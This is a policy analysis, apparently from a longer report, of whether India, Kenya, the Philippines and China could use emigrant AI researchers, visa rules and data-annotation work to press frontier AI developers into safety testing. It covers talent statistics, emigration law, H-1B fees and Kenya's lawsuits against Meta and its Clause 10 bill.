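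A government could exempt safety testing and the labelling of harmful text, and withhold only work that makes a model more profitable. But the same contractor may do both kinds of work in one week without knowing what either is for, and a developer would have good reason to describe ordinary work as safety testing. The developer also decides how to use the workers it has left, so if it were short of people a month before a release, it could take them off testing to finish the training.

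## Do researchers and engineers abroad give their home countries influence?

Many AI researchers and engineers come from India and China, but their home governments have few ways to make them stop work once they have settled in the United States. Otherwise, they would seem to give their home countries much more leverage than data workers do, because they are harder to replace. A developer can usually replace an ordinary annotator within weeks, but learning to run the training of a frontier model takes years, and few people have done it.

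### Where top researchers come from

Developers don't publish the nationalities of their staff, so the best evidence comes from conference papers. The now-closed think tank MacroPolo sampled authors at NeurIPS, perhaps the top AI conference, and compared where they had earned their first degrees with where they worked. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the results for 2019. Of the 675 researchers sampled, 29 percent had earned their first degrees in China and 20 percent in the United States, and 59 percent worked at American institutions.

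The Economist applied the same method to almost 4,000 authors from the December 2025 conference. Half had started in China and only 12 percent in the United States. Chinese organisations employed about 37 percent of them and American ones 32 percent.

The national origins of researchers working in America are more relevant to leverage over American developers. The 2022 row combines two sources. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* puts researchers of American and Chinese origin together at 75 percent, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts those of Chinese origin at 38 percent.

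| NeurIPS authors at American institutions | First degree in the US | First degree in China | First degree elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31% | 27% | 42% (India 11%) |
| 2022 | 37% | 38% | 25% |
| 2025 | about 35% | about 35% | about 30% |

India is the only other supplier country with a large share. If that share moved in line with the "elsewhere" column, it was about 6.5 percent in 2022 and 8 percent in 2025. India did better in MacroPolo's small "elite" group. ThePrint's *12 per cent of elite AI researchers come from India* reports that in 2019 India produced more of that group than any country except the United States. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, noted that none of the Indian researchers in that group worked in India.

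That was still nearly true in 2025. The Economist's country-by-country count lists 28 top researchers working in India and one in Kenya, compared with 1,810 in the United States. It doesn't list the Philippines.

### Engineers and citizens

Conference authorship is an imperfect guide to who works for AI developers. The Economist points out that Chinese academics need conference papers to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers work in secretive labs. It also found that 15 percent of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including designers and marketing staff, had a degree from a Chinese institution, but a leaked list described half the researchers in Meta's new "superintelligence lab" as being from China. China's share seems to be highest among the few people closest to the research.

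India probably contributes more through the larger body of engineers. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), it produces more graduates with AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States, while China produces more bachelor's graduates and more PhDs. India has a 71 percent share of H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners, according to a headline in Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). Most of those engineers have nothing to do with frontier models, and many work for IT outsourcing firms.

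None of these measures shows how many people a home government could legally instruct. MacroPolo assigns each researcher a country of origin based on where they took their first degree. Someone who graduated in Delhi and became an American citizen ten years ago counts as Indian, although India no longer has any claim on them. The method can also count people who grew up in India as American. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI researcher, grew up in India and moved to the United States after he turned 18. If he took his first degree in the United States, he would count as American.

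### What a developer would lose

If every Indian researcher stopped work on the same day, American institutions might lose between a fifteenth and a ninth of their top people. If this happened in the middle of a training run, it could easily cost a developer more than the 23-day delay that made refusal too expensive in the earlier example.

A government that could only stop new people from going abroad would have a much weaker threat. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere, a loss of about 2.3 percent a year. If Indians left American institutions at the same rate and made up 11 percent of the American pool, ending new arrivals from India would shrink the pool by about 0.25 percent in the first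 year, assuming the rest of it stayed the same size. If the pool would otherwise have grown by 10 percent, with India keeping its share, it would end the year a little over 1 percent smaller than expected.

Even stopping graduates from leaving would take time to affect AI developers, because many researchers come to the United States for a doctorate first. If India did this tomorrow, a developer might not notice until the 2030s.

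Developers may well have lost good people because of the steep fall in arrivals that Chatham House reported, but they have continued to train and release better models. India alone could hardly reduce arrivals by as much.

### What a home government controls

The right to leave is the first legal obstacle. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to which India, Kenya and the Philippines are all parties, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. In 1999 the UN committee that interprets the covenant said that stopping someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets would fail this test.

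A government might argue that a dangerous model threatens its national security. It would have to show that keeping a particular graduate at home was necessary to reduce the danger, which would be hard when the developer could hire somebody else. National courts might also object. Kenya's constitution guarantees the right to leave the country. The Philippine constitution allows limits on travel only for national security, public safety or public health. In *Maneka Gandhi v. Union of India* (1978), India's Supreme Court held that the government could not take away a passport without a fair procedure.

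These countries have exit permits, mainly to protect poorer migrants. India's Emigration Act of 1983 required clearance for some workers going to certain countries, but its rules exempted people with more education, which would include nearly every AI engineer. The Philippines requires a clearance from people leaving for jobs abroad. Governments have used such systems to stop nurses or domestic workers from going abroad to work, but the systems don't cover a software engineer who leaves on a student visa and finds a job later.

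In the early 1970s, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed taxing skilled emigrants from poor countries rather than stopping them from leaving. The receiving countries would collect a surtax on the migrants' incomes and pass it on for development. At 10 percent, an engineer earning $500,000 would pay $50,000 a year. This is a reasonable way to compensate a country for educating people who leave. It would do little for safety, because the engineer would pay the tax whether or not the employer tested its models, and the United States would have to agree to collect it.

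A home government has few ways to collect such a tax by itself. Eritrea charges its citizens abroad 2 percent of their income and withholds passports and other documents from those who don't pay, which works only on people who still need them. In 1972 the Soviet Union began to demand that educated emigrants repay the cost of their degrees before leaving. The US Congress responded with the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration.

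Other tools bind only people who have accepted some obligation. A government can recall its own employees, such as scientists on secondment, but not an engineer at Google. A scholarship bond obliges a student to come home and work for some years or repay the money, but a developer that badly wanted to hire the student could pay off the bond.

American law comes closest to giving home governments a say over people who have already arrived. Some exchange visitors on J-1 visas must go home for two years before they can switch to an H-1B. One way to avoid this is to get a statement from their government that it has no objection, which the government could refuse to provide. But the rule mainly covers people with government funding or with skills on a State Department list, and the department took India and China off that list in December 2024.

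Threatening to revoke citizenship is a weak way for home countries to influence emigrants. Indians who become citizens of another country automatically lose their Indian citizenship, so India cannot use this threat against those most firmly settled in the United States. Kenya and the Philippines allow dual citizenship, but revoking an emigrant's citizenship would also end whatever legal authority the government still had over that person.

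Cancelling passports or refusing to renew them would do more damage. People on temporary visas need a valid passport to travel and usually to extend their stay. Per-country limits on green cards keep many Indians on such visas for years, so India could reach even some engineers who have lived in the United States for a long time. But India would be punishing its own citizens for their employer's testing policy, and Washington could let them stay anyway, so an elected Indian government is unlikely to try it.

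### China's travel limits

China is the best test of how much a determined government can control, because it has the researchers and faces few legal limits at home. (It signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.)

In March 2025, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives to avoid the United States because of concerns about data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026, officials had told selected founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any trip abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The government had long required this of nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, but it was now applying the requirement to private firms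 and choosing people for their importance to the country rather than their rank.

In September, China tightened the limits again and began requiring the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get approval too, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). New border rules that took effect the same month allow exit bans for people who break technology-export rules in ways that endanger industrial or technological security. The rules also allow bans of six months to three years for people who return home after committing crimes abroad that endanger national security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator said that people with legitimate reasons to travel need not worry.

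The reports about individuals rest on anonymous sources, and nobody knows how many people the limits cover. But it is fairly clear that China imposed the limits to keep know-how in the country, and there is no sign that it has offered to relax them in return for anything an American developer might do.

China did change a frontier developer's plans in April 2026, when it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. It reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while it investigated. This is about as close as any government has come to using control over AI staff against an American developer. China could do this because the co-founders were within its borders and it claimed authority over the sale. It had no similar control over the Chinese researchers already working for Meta in California.

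Most researchers and engineers who settled abroad have stayed there. The 87 in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample remained in the United States through six years of visa delays, a pandemic and suspicion of espionage, while China's own AI industry offered better and better jobs. Forty-one of them now work for companies and 40 are professors.

Other data suggest that returning has become more common. The Economist found that 28 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree were back in China by 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019. Johnston and Zegart report in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* that 70.3 percent of the DeepSeek contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But people who contribute to a Chinese company's papers are far more likely than others to live in China, so that figure is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general. Across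 all fields, the number of scientists returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to a Stanford study described in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*.

Most of the change that the travel limits are meant to achieve happened before they began. Only about a third of authors with Chinese first degrees at the 2019 conference had stayed in China, compared with 68 percent in 2025. The Economist attributes this to better universities, generous pay and grants, and a less welcoming United States.

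The limits could even work against their purpose. As Bloomberg points out, an ambitious student who expects to lose the freedom to travel after joining DeepSeek has a reason to leave China first. The data can't yet show whether this is happening, because the latest NeurIPS sample is from before the approvals began.

Copying this policy would achieve little for India, because China restricts people who work at home and India's best researchers work abroad. India has its own developers, such as Sarvam, but stopping their engineers from travelling would not affect OpenAI. To keep future researchers at home, the government would have to stop huge numbers of 22-year-olds from leaving for graduate school, before anyone could tell which of them would become important researchers. Indian courts and middle-class voters would probably end such a ban quickly. The Philippines already has offices that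 check departing workers, and Kenya could set some up, but neither country has enough AI researchers for these checks to influence frontier developers.

China's example also shows that a state can put pressure on emigrants through their families, which is a harsher method. A state that can stop a researcher's parents from travelling can pressure someone who left years ago. There is no public evidence that China has used this method to influence a developer's safety practices, and a government that used it to get better testing would struggle to present itself as acting responsibly.

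### American visa rules

The US government has much more say than any home government over whether foreign engineers can work for American developers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions, mostly for workers outside the United States. Employers had previously paid roughly $2,000 to $5,000. According to Gulf News' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (2026), the order did not generally apply to renewals or to foreign students already in the country. Many AI researchers first come as students, so their usual route stayed open.

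The $100,000 payment for new H-1B visas is not in force. In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In September Trump extended the order imposing the payment for another year. On 30 September a court in California also blocked it (National Law Review, *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). The government has appealed both rulings. Immigration officials have begun to approve some petitions without the payment, according to an immigration law firm quoted in Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* (2026).

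A second fee could replace it. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every new petition that counts towards the annual cap of about 85,000 visas. Unlike the first fee, this one would also apply to foreign students already in the United States. It was still a proposal in mid-November, according to Pabian Law (2026). If it takes effect, it will resemble Bhagwati's tax, except that the United States will keep the money.

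Frontier developers could afford to hire this way. A company that hired 500 engineers in a year would pay about $52 million, or about 0.3 percent of the $19 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on research and development in 2025. The other new rules also seem to favour developers over ordinary employers. The United States now weights its visa lottery by wage level, which helps companies that pay a lot. Another rule, now in final review, would raise the minimum wages for H-1B workers. In the version proposed in March, the benchmark for the most senior workers would rise from the 67th to the 88th percentile of wages for their occupation and area, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (2026). Developers probably pay more than that already. The White House says that registrations by the largest IT outsourcing firms have fallen by 92 percent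 since the 2025 order.

These rules make an Indian threat to withhold engineers hard to believe. The United States is already turning away Indian workers India wants it to accept, so if India stopped them from going, it would give the Trump administration part of what it wants. If fewer Indians applied, a developer's candidates from other countries would have a better chance in the lottery.

If a home country tried to direct its researchers and engineers in the United States, they could suffer most. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students last year, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. The Economist also reports that some Chinese researchers at American AI meetings feel they have to explain that they aren't corporate spies. If New Delhi asked Indians at OpenAI to put pressure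 on the company, American officials would have grounds to treat them with the same suspicion. Washington can act quickly on such worries, as it did with its June 2026 directive barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

### Offices in India

Visa limits also encourage companies to hire people where they live. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has moved to expand in India as visa rules have tightened, according to Gulf News. OpenAI opened an office in Delhi in August 2025 and announced two more, in Mumbai and Bengaluru, for late 2026, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI for India* (2026). Anthropic has opened its second Asian office in Bengaluru.

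So far, OpenAI's and Anthropic's jobs in India mostly involve working with customers. Makhana Mornings' *What global AI companies are hiring for in India* (2026) looked at public listings in November. OpenAI wanted a manager for the team that helps large clients use its models. Anthropic wanted someone to work out where its model Claude would fit in a client's systems, a job the company classes as pre-sales. Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026) reports that OpenAI is building Hindi voices and trying to attract Indian developers and businesses. If India closed OpenAI's offices there, the company would lose sales but could still train its next model on schedule.

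India nevertheless has more legal power over staff in Bengaluru than over staff in San Francisco. Its 2021 rules for large social media companies already require a compliance officer who lives in India and can be prosecuted if the company breaks the rules. The government could require the same of frontier developers and make the officer responsible for a safety condition, such as sending incident reports to an Indian agency. The officer would need information from head office, which might be useful in itself. But a government could use its power over local AI staff to demand censorship as easily as testing. In 2021, Delhi police visited Twitter's offices after the company labelled a post by a ruling-party politician as manipulated media. This risk gives developers a reason to keep researchers and trained models elsewhere.

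Such a rule gets its force mainly from the Indian market. India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users by February 2026, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI hires Pragya Misra to lead India, South Asia business development* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI has begun to process data from Indian business users inside the country. India's central bank has long required this of financial firms, and OpenAI wants them as customers. By limiting who can sell to Indian banks, the rule seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour more than India's thousands of engineers abroad have.

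Returning researchers could also help their governments verify developers' promises, which is one of the weakest points in any deal over safety. Anadkat came back to India this year to start a company, and he says in Chatterjee's *‘India now has the ingredients to build frontier AI’* (2026) that people at OpenAI and Anthropic have asked him about doing the same. He finds it easy to hire people with raw ability and much harder to find anyone who has "trained, evaluated and operated frontier systems at scale". A government would need people with that experience to check whether a developer had tested a model seriously, and even a dozen of them at a public testing body would improve India's ability to do so. India would have to compete with developers' pay to hire them, and would also need to give them enough computing power to do the work. Anadkat puts the country's available stock at close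 to 15,000 specialised chips.

### When models write the code

AI developers increasingly use their own models to write the code that engineers used to write. This could make the remaining staff more valuable or easier to do without, depending on what limits the pace of research.

Suppose an experiment takes a researcher four days of programming and one day of deciding what to try and what the result means. The researcher can finish four experiments in a month of 20 working days. If a model does the programming and the researcher spends only half a day supervising it, each experiment takes a day and a half, and the researcher can finish about 13. If the researcher left, the developer would then lose about 13 experiments a month instead of four.

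But experiments also need chips. Suppose the developer has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, which took 25 researchers before automation and now takes eight. If it has kept all 25 and three Indian researchers leave, the other 22 can still run all 100 experiments. Before automation, it would have lost 12 experiments a month.

Many companies are probably closer to the second case for ordinary engineering, since developers are spending enormous sums on chips and still want more. The first case seems more likely for a small group who can choose the right experiments or rescue a failing training run. Anadkat's difficulty in hiring also suggests this, and he considers talent harder to get than computing power or capital. As a founder trying to recruit, he has an interest in saying so, but the pay developers offer their best researchers suggests they agree.

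India would probably lose more influence from this change than China, because more of its contribution comes from engineers whose work models can do. It would keep some, given how well Indian graduates did in MacroPolo's elite group. But developers will spend the most to keep the researchers whom automation makes more valuable. They can pay any visa fee or scholarship bond and hire lawyers to get these researchers green cards, after which an Indian passport matters much less. Any power these researchers have over a developer is their own, and they may not want to use it the way their home government would.

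## Could supplier governments attach conditions to data work, and would they?

A supplier government could attach safety conditions to data work done through outsourcing firms, but it would struggle to impose them on task platforms. Kenya, India and the Philippines have shown little interest in trying. All three have been changing their laws to attract outsourcing, and both houses of Kenya's parliament have voted for a bill meant to protect foreign clients from lawsuits that Kenyan courts had allowed. None of the three appears to have tied the supply of data workers to how a developer tests or releases its models.

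### Five legal tools

| Tool | Whom it binds | How to avoid it | Cost to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for outsourcing firms | Firms with staff in the country | Move the work to task platforms or a neighbouring country | Fewer firms set up there |
| Client liability for workers | The developer, if local courts can reach it | Put more subcontractors in between | Clients leave to avoid lawsuits |
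| Data-protection limits | Anyone who processes personal data there | Send data that identifies nobody | Burdens on unrelated businesses |
| Tax and special-zone rules | Firms that want the tax break | Give up the tax break | Small, unless firms leave |
| Ban on serving a named developer | Every resident, on paper | Borrowed accounts and undisclosed clients | Lost wages, possible American retaliation |

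The most direct route would be to require outsourcing firms to hold a licence, which they could lose by working for a developer that had refused the safety condition. The government could publish a list of developers that met the condition, so that firms wouldn't have to report anything confidential about their clients. But a firm several contracts removed from the developer may not know whose model it is working on. It would need a written assurance from the company that hired it, and if that company were a contractor in Delaware, for example, a Kenyan inspector couldn't punish it for lying.

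Licences also don't cover people who have no employer. *AI and the African Gig Economy*, from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, explains that Kenyan data annotators usually count as independent contractors, which leaves them without a minimum wage or paid leave. The European Union has started to close the same gap with its 2024 directive on platform work, which makes platforms tell workers how they assign tasks and calculate pay, and requires human oversight of decisions such as suspending an account. A supplier country could copy these rules and also require platforms to disclose their clients. But Europe can enforce its rules partly because platforms want its customers, and a task platform that has workers but no customers in Kenya could stop hiring there.

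Client liability makes a developer legally responsible for workers it doesn't formally employ. This does nothing for safety on its own, but it lets workers sue the developer in a local court, which might order the developer to hand over documents about what the workers were training. A government could also waive the liability for clients that publish their test results. This would give developers a reason to publish, but workers would lose the right to sue them.

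Data-protection law covers information about identifiable people. It would apply to the footage from Meta's smart glasses but probably to little of the data produced by ranking a chatbot's answers. A government can act quickly when the data is plainly personal. In August 2023 Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scanned people's irises in return for cryptocurrency. In May 2025 the High Court ordered it to delete the data it had collected from Kenyans. Worldcoin needed staff with scanners in public places, which made it much easier to stop than a website that hands out ranking tasks.

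A government could attach a safety condition to a tax break, because firms have to apply for it, but the break is often worth less to a firm than the client it might lose by complying. Suppose an outsourcing firm in a Philippine special economic zone has revenue of $100 million, direct costs of $70 million and other costs of $20 million. At the normal 25 percent rate it would owe $2.5 million on its $10 million profit. In the zone it can instead pay 5 percent of its gross income (revenue minus direct costs), or $1.5 million, which saves it $1 million. By SOMO's figures, a single client can provide 14 percent of a vendor's revenue or more. Losing a client of that size would cost this firm about $4.2 million in gross income. Exemptions from import duties and sales taxes add to the value of being in the zone, but the firm might still give up the tax break to keep the client.

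A ban on serving a named developer would cover freelancers as well as firms. Some freelancers would keep working through borrowed accounts, as Kenyans did after Remotasks left, and even moderate evasion would weaken the threat a lot. Take the earlier example of a developer that spends $200 million a year on work in one country and would pay 25 percent more to replace it. Suppose half the work goes through outsourcing firms and half through platforms, and the ban stops 90 percent of the firms' work but only 30 percent of the platforms'. Replacing the $120 million of work it stopped would cost the developer an extra $30 million, instead of $50 million if all the work stopped. A week of testing would cost about $46 million, so the developer would no longer gain by conceding even that.

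### Trade law and trade pressure

The World Trade Organization's services treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), would probably not prevent a government from attaching conditions to data work. GATS covers work that someone in Manila does for a client in California, but its main obligations concern how a country treats services and suppliers from other members. The WTO's treaty on goods bans most limits on exports, and GATS has no equivalent rule. A government could therefore restrict what its own people and firms sell abroad without clearly breaking the treaty.

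Trade rules may limit the conditions a government can place on foreign-owned outsourcing firms. If a French company runs an annotation centre in India, GATS treats it as a French supplier. India promised some market access for computer services in the 1990s, so capping that company's contracts or output might break the promise. A licence with stricter terms for American-owned firms than for Chinese-owned ones could also be challenged.

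A government accused of breaking GATS could rely on its exceptions for public order, human life and health, or security, but it would have to show that the measure didn't discriminate arbitrarily. In a 2005 case over online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting public morals could justify US restrictions on foreign betting sites, but the United States had not shown that it applied the same ban to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races. A rule that covers every developer above a training threshold would be easier to defend than a minister's decision to name one company. Enforcement is weak in any case, because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses can stall the case by appealing.

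American retaliation is a more serious danger. India taxed foreign companies' online advertising from 2016 and their online sales from 2020. In January 2021 the US Trade Representative found that the second tax discriminated against American companies, and Washington later threatened tariffs. India had abolished both taxes by April 2025. A safety condition wouldn't raise money for India as those taxes did, so the government would have less reason to put up with the threat of tariffs.

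### The Kenyan lawsuits against Meta

Kenya has established more legal power over a frontier developer than India or the Philippines have, though its courts acted at the request of former workers, not the government. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias 2026) describes three suits.

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and poor mental health support. Meta argued that the Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over it because it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland. On 6 February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case, partly because Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there.

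The two sides then argued for almost a year over matters such as how to notify Meta of the case, until January 2024, when Gakeri allowed Motaung to serve papers abroad. Parliament could spare later claimants this delay by requiring AI developers to appoint a Kenyan agent to receive summonses. Kenya already requires this of international non-profit organisations, according to ENS's *Kenya In Brief* (2026), a law firm's bulletin.

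A group of 183 moderators filed the second suit in March 2023, after Meta had moved the work from Sama to Majorel. They alleged unfair dismissal and said that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. (Nothias puts the case name *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms* above the third suit, but one of the post's footnotes links it to this one, and the number of petitioners fits.) An employment judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", in part because they had worked in Meta's software. On 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide medical and psychological care.

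That reasoning could extend to data workers, who often label in a client's software as well. But the orders were temporary and proved hard to enforce. Mediation failed later in 2023, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of buying time. In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

The Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in both cases on 20 September 2024, which cleared the cases for trial. *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* (Mutura, 2025) reported that they were still in pretrial a year later, and Nothias described all three suits as ongoing in March 2026. The courts have decided that Kenyans can sue Meta, but a developer might release several models in the time that decision took. They have not yet decided whether Meta did anything wrong.

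The third suit comes closest to a safety condition. Two Ethiopian researchers and a Kenyan human rights group filed it in the High Court in December 2022, arguing that Facebook had amplified hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war. They want the court to make Meta demote such posts, hire enough moderators who speak the right languages and set up a $1.6 billion fund for victims. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case. If the plaintiffs won, a Kenyan court would be ordering a frontier developer to change how one of its products works. However, the claim rests on harm to users and would be just as strong if Meta had never employed anyone in Kenya.

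### Clause 10

Seven weeks after the Court of Appeal's ruling, the government's leader in the Senate, Aaron Cheruiyot, introduced the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill (Senate Bill 51 of 2024), which changes the employment law for outsourcing firms in Clause 10. *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes President William Ruto telling a town hall meeting in Nairobi on 9 December that "we have changed the law, so nobody will take you to court again". He was referring to Sama, which he said had planned to move to Uganda "because many of us were giving them trouble".

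Ruto was wrong to say that the bill had already passed Parliament and that it would stop people from suing Sama. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* quotes wording that would make an outsourcing firm responsible for any claim under an employee's contract. The firm could not argue in its defence that someone else benefited from the work. Perrigo reports that the text also explicitly keeps the firm's clients out of such lawsuits, and the workers who oppose the bill read it the same way. TechCabal and the lawyers it consulted mainly saw a heavier burden on outsourcing firms, and one lawyer thought this might put off investors.

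Cheruiyot defended the change as good for unemployed young people and said that "industry players" had asked for it, without naming them. Meta told TIME that it had not lobbied for the change. Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) reports that the Kenya Private Sector Alliance and the Kenya Association of Manufacturers wanted responsibility to stay largely with the outsourcing firm. Tech workers wanted responsibility to extend to the companies that control or benefit from their work.

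President Ruto's account of Sama shows how an outsourcing firm can pressure its host government by talking of moving to another supplier country. Sama's talk of moving to Uganda was enough to win his support, although the company would have had to train annotators in Kampala and rebuild its operation. Even with his support, Sama laid off more than 1,100 people in Nairobi in 2026 after losing its Meta contract.

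In September 2025, after the Senate passed the bill, about 35 tech workers asked the High Court to stop it. They argued that senators had ignored the public and that technology companies had captured the process. The Senate replied that the petition was speculative and breached the separation of powers, and that courts could still intervene once the bill became law (Wanjiku 2025, *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law*). In June 2026, the High Court declined to intervene.

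The National Assembly then took public comments until 9 July. *Kenya: Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, described Clause 10 to members as a way to recognise remote workers as employees. It does not mention him saying anything about who would be liable. Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* reports that gig workers asked for changes to three clauses they thought favoured foreign investors over local workers. The Assembly passed the bill on 19 August.

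Business Day wrote on 25 September that the bill was awaiting Ruto's signature. It was not among the four bills he signed on 8 September (KBC, *Ruto assents to four laws on public finance, aviation, population*, 2026) or the six he signed on 26 November (allAfrica, *Kenya: Ruto Signs Six Bills Into Law*, 2026). Under Kenya's constitution, a bill becomes law if the president neither signs it nor sends it back within 14 days of receiving it. So if Ruto did have the bill in September, it should have become law or gone back to parliament by mid-October.

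One possible explanation is that members of the Assembly had amended it. A Senate bill that they amend has to return to the Senate, as happened to an elections bill in October, according to Capital FM's *MP Recall*. By late November there was no report that Clause 10 had taken effect. (Ruto did sign a Business Laws (Amendment) Bill in December 2024, two days after the town hall meeting, but that was a separate law with the same title. Among other things, it raised the capital that banks must hold.)

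Clause 10 may not end the cases against Meta. Mutemi told Perrigo that they rest on constitutional rights and could go ahead whatever happened to employment law. The clause would matter more for future claims by data workers, many of which would probably be ordinary disputes over pay and dismissal. Kenya would also lose a possible means of influencing developers. The courts had created a legal risk that foreign clients evidently disliked, and the government could have offered to remove it only for clients that accepted a safety condition. The bill instead removes it for every client, in the hope of more jobs.

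The same bill would also recognise remote workers as employees, so labour inspectors could cover home-based annotators who work for outsourcing firms. It would require foreign investors to register with the investment authority before they invest, according to Radio Generation's *National Assembly invites public views on Business Laws Amendment Bill*, and would regulate the certificates they receive. A later government could add conditions to those certificates, but a frontier developer that hires Kenyans only through contractors would not need one.

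### Kenya's other rules

Some parts of Kenya's policy outside Clause 10 point towards tighter control. Radio Generation's *Kenya targets AI firms with new worker protection rules* reports that Kenya has proposed duty-of-care standards for AI companies and outsourcing firms, covering workers' safety, fair treatment and wellbeing. These standards would not cover the models, but they might still help, because an inspector allowed into an annotation centre to check on counselling could also ask which clients it serves.

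The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 would have gone further by creating a commissioner who could register and audit AI systems and investigate complaints. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that a Senate committee rejected the bill in October 2026 because it considered the penalties too harsh and the duties too heavy for a young industry. Fines would have reached 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or a percentage of turnover, and some offences would have carried up to two years in prison.

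The committee worried about small Kenyan companies that adapt free models for farming or lending. That concern wouldn't apply to a rule limited to frontier developers, since Kenya has none. The flat fine would be negligible for a company of OpenAI's size, so the percentage of turnover would have been the only real penalty.

Even if the bill had passed, Kenya might have struggled to run the system. Capital FM (2026) reports that the ICT ministry was drafting its own AI policy while the data-protection office was preparing guidance on AI. The ministry's policy included oversight bodies that might have overlapped with the commissioner. The government's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 needs about 152 billion shillings (roughly $1.2 billion), but the 2026–27 budget sets aside no money specifically for it. Kenya would therefore find it hard to pay for a team able to judge whether OpenAI had tested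 a model properly.

In July 2026 Kenya's Cabinet adopted an outsourcing policy and set up a committee of ministers on AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*). The committee coordinates AI policy across ministries, so it is a natural place to discuss a safety condition, but there is no public sign that it has done so. Most of the surrounding laws aim to attract companies. The Technopolis Act, which took effect in 2026, creates technology cities with a single office for licences and permits, and lets a minister offer investors special incentives. President Ruto signed it along with tax and special economic zone bills that his office said would make Kenya more attractive to investors (Office of the President of Kenya, *President Ruto Assents to Income Tax, SEZ and Technopolis Bills*).

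Kenya is willing to set conditions for foreign companies when it expects jobs in return. The Standard's *MPs pass Local Content Bill to boost local industries* describes a bill, now awaiting President Ruto's signature, that would make foreign companies buy Kenyan goods and services, train Kenyans and file a plan for a government committee to approve. The first version required them to buy at least 60 percent locally. MPs replaced this with thresholds that vary by industry, and gave the private sector seats on the committee. A safety condition could also require companies to file a plan for a committee to approve, but it would lack the support of domestic suppliers, who stand to gain from this bill and can lobby for it.

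Political incentives mostly explain the pattern. CIPIT puts youth unemployment in Kenya at around 26 percent and the number of digital gig workers at more than 2.4 million in 2023. Capital FM gives 1.9 million for digital and digitally enabled work. Both counts include far more than data work, but they show how many voters might feel threatened if the government confronted foreign clients. James Oyange, a former moderator, told Business Day that the government was "taking Big Tech's side". From Ruto's point of view, the workers who lose a lawsuit are few compared with the young people hoping for outsourcing jobs.

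### India

India used to have something close to a licensing system for outsourcing. Call centres and similar firms had to register as "other service providers" with the telecoms department, which could inspect them. In November 2020 the government abolished the registration requirement and exempted firms that handle only data from these rules. It wanted to make it easier to do business in India and to let people work from home. India could bring registration back, but its technology industry employs millions of people, and the firms that asked for registration to be abolished would probably oppose its return.

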